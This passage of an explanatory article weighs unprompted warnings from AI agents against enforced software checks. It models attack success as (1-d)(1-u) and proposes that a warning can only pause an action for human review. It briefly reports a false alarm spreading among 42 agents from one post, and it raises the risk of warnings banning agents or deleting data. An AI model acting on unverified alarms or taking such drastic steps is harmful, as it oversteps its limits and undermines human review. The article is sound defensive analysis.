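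### What unprompted warnings could add

Designed defences work against the attacks their designers foresaw. CoopGuard's coordinator chooses among five responses, and PocketAgents' software accepts only listed actions. An agent that mentions something odd can draw attention to an attack the designers did not foresee, as the agents on Microsoft's platform did when they began to discuss the testers' methods.

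Suppose an enforced check stops a share *d* of attacks, and unprompted warnings stop a share *u* of those that get past it. The share of attacks that succeed is then

$$(1-d)(1-u)$$

If a check stops 90% of attacks and warnings stop 30% of the rest, 7% of attacks succeed instead of 10%. That is a useful gain for little effort, but it depends on keeping the check strict. If the owner trusts the agents to look after one another and loosens the check until it stops only 80%, 14% of attacks succeed, which is more than with the strict check alone. The real value of *u* may also be lower than agents' general record suggests, because the attacks that get past a check may be the ones that agents find hardest to recognise.

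False warnings would also do less damage if a warning could only pause one action and ask a person to review it, without being able to ban an agent, delete anything or change anyone's instructions. A false alarm would then cause some delay and take some of the reviewer's time. The reviewer would need a record of where each claim came from, which Microsoft Research also recommends. With such a record, a reviewer could have traced much of the alarm among the 42 agents to one post. If a warning proved correct, the reviewer could turn it into a rule that software enforces, so the protection would no longer depend on whether the agents remembered it.
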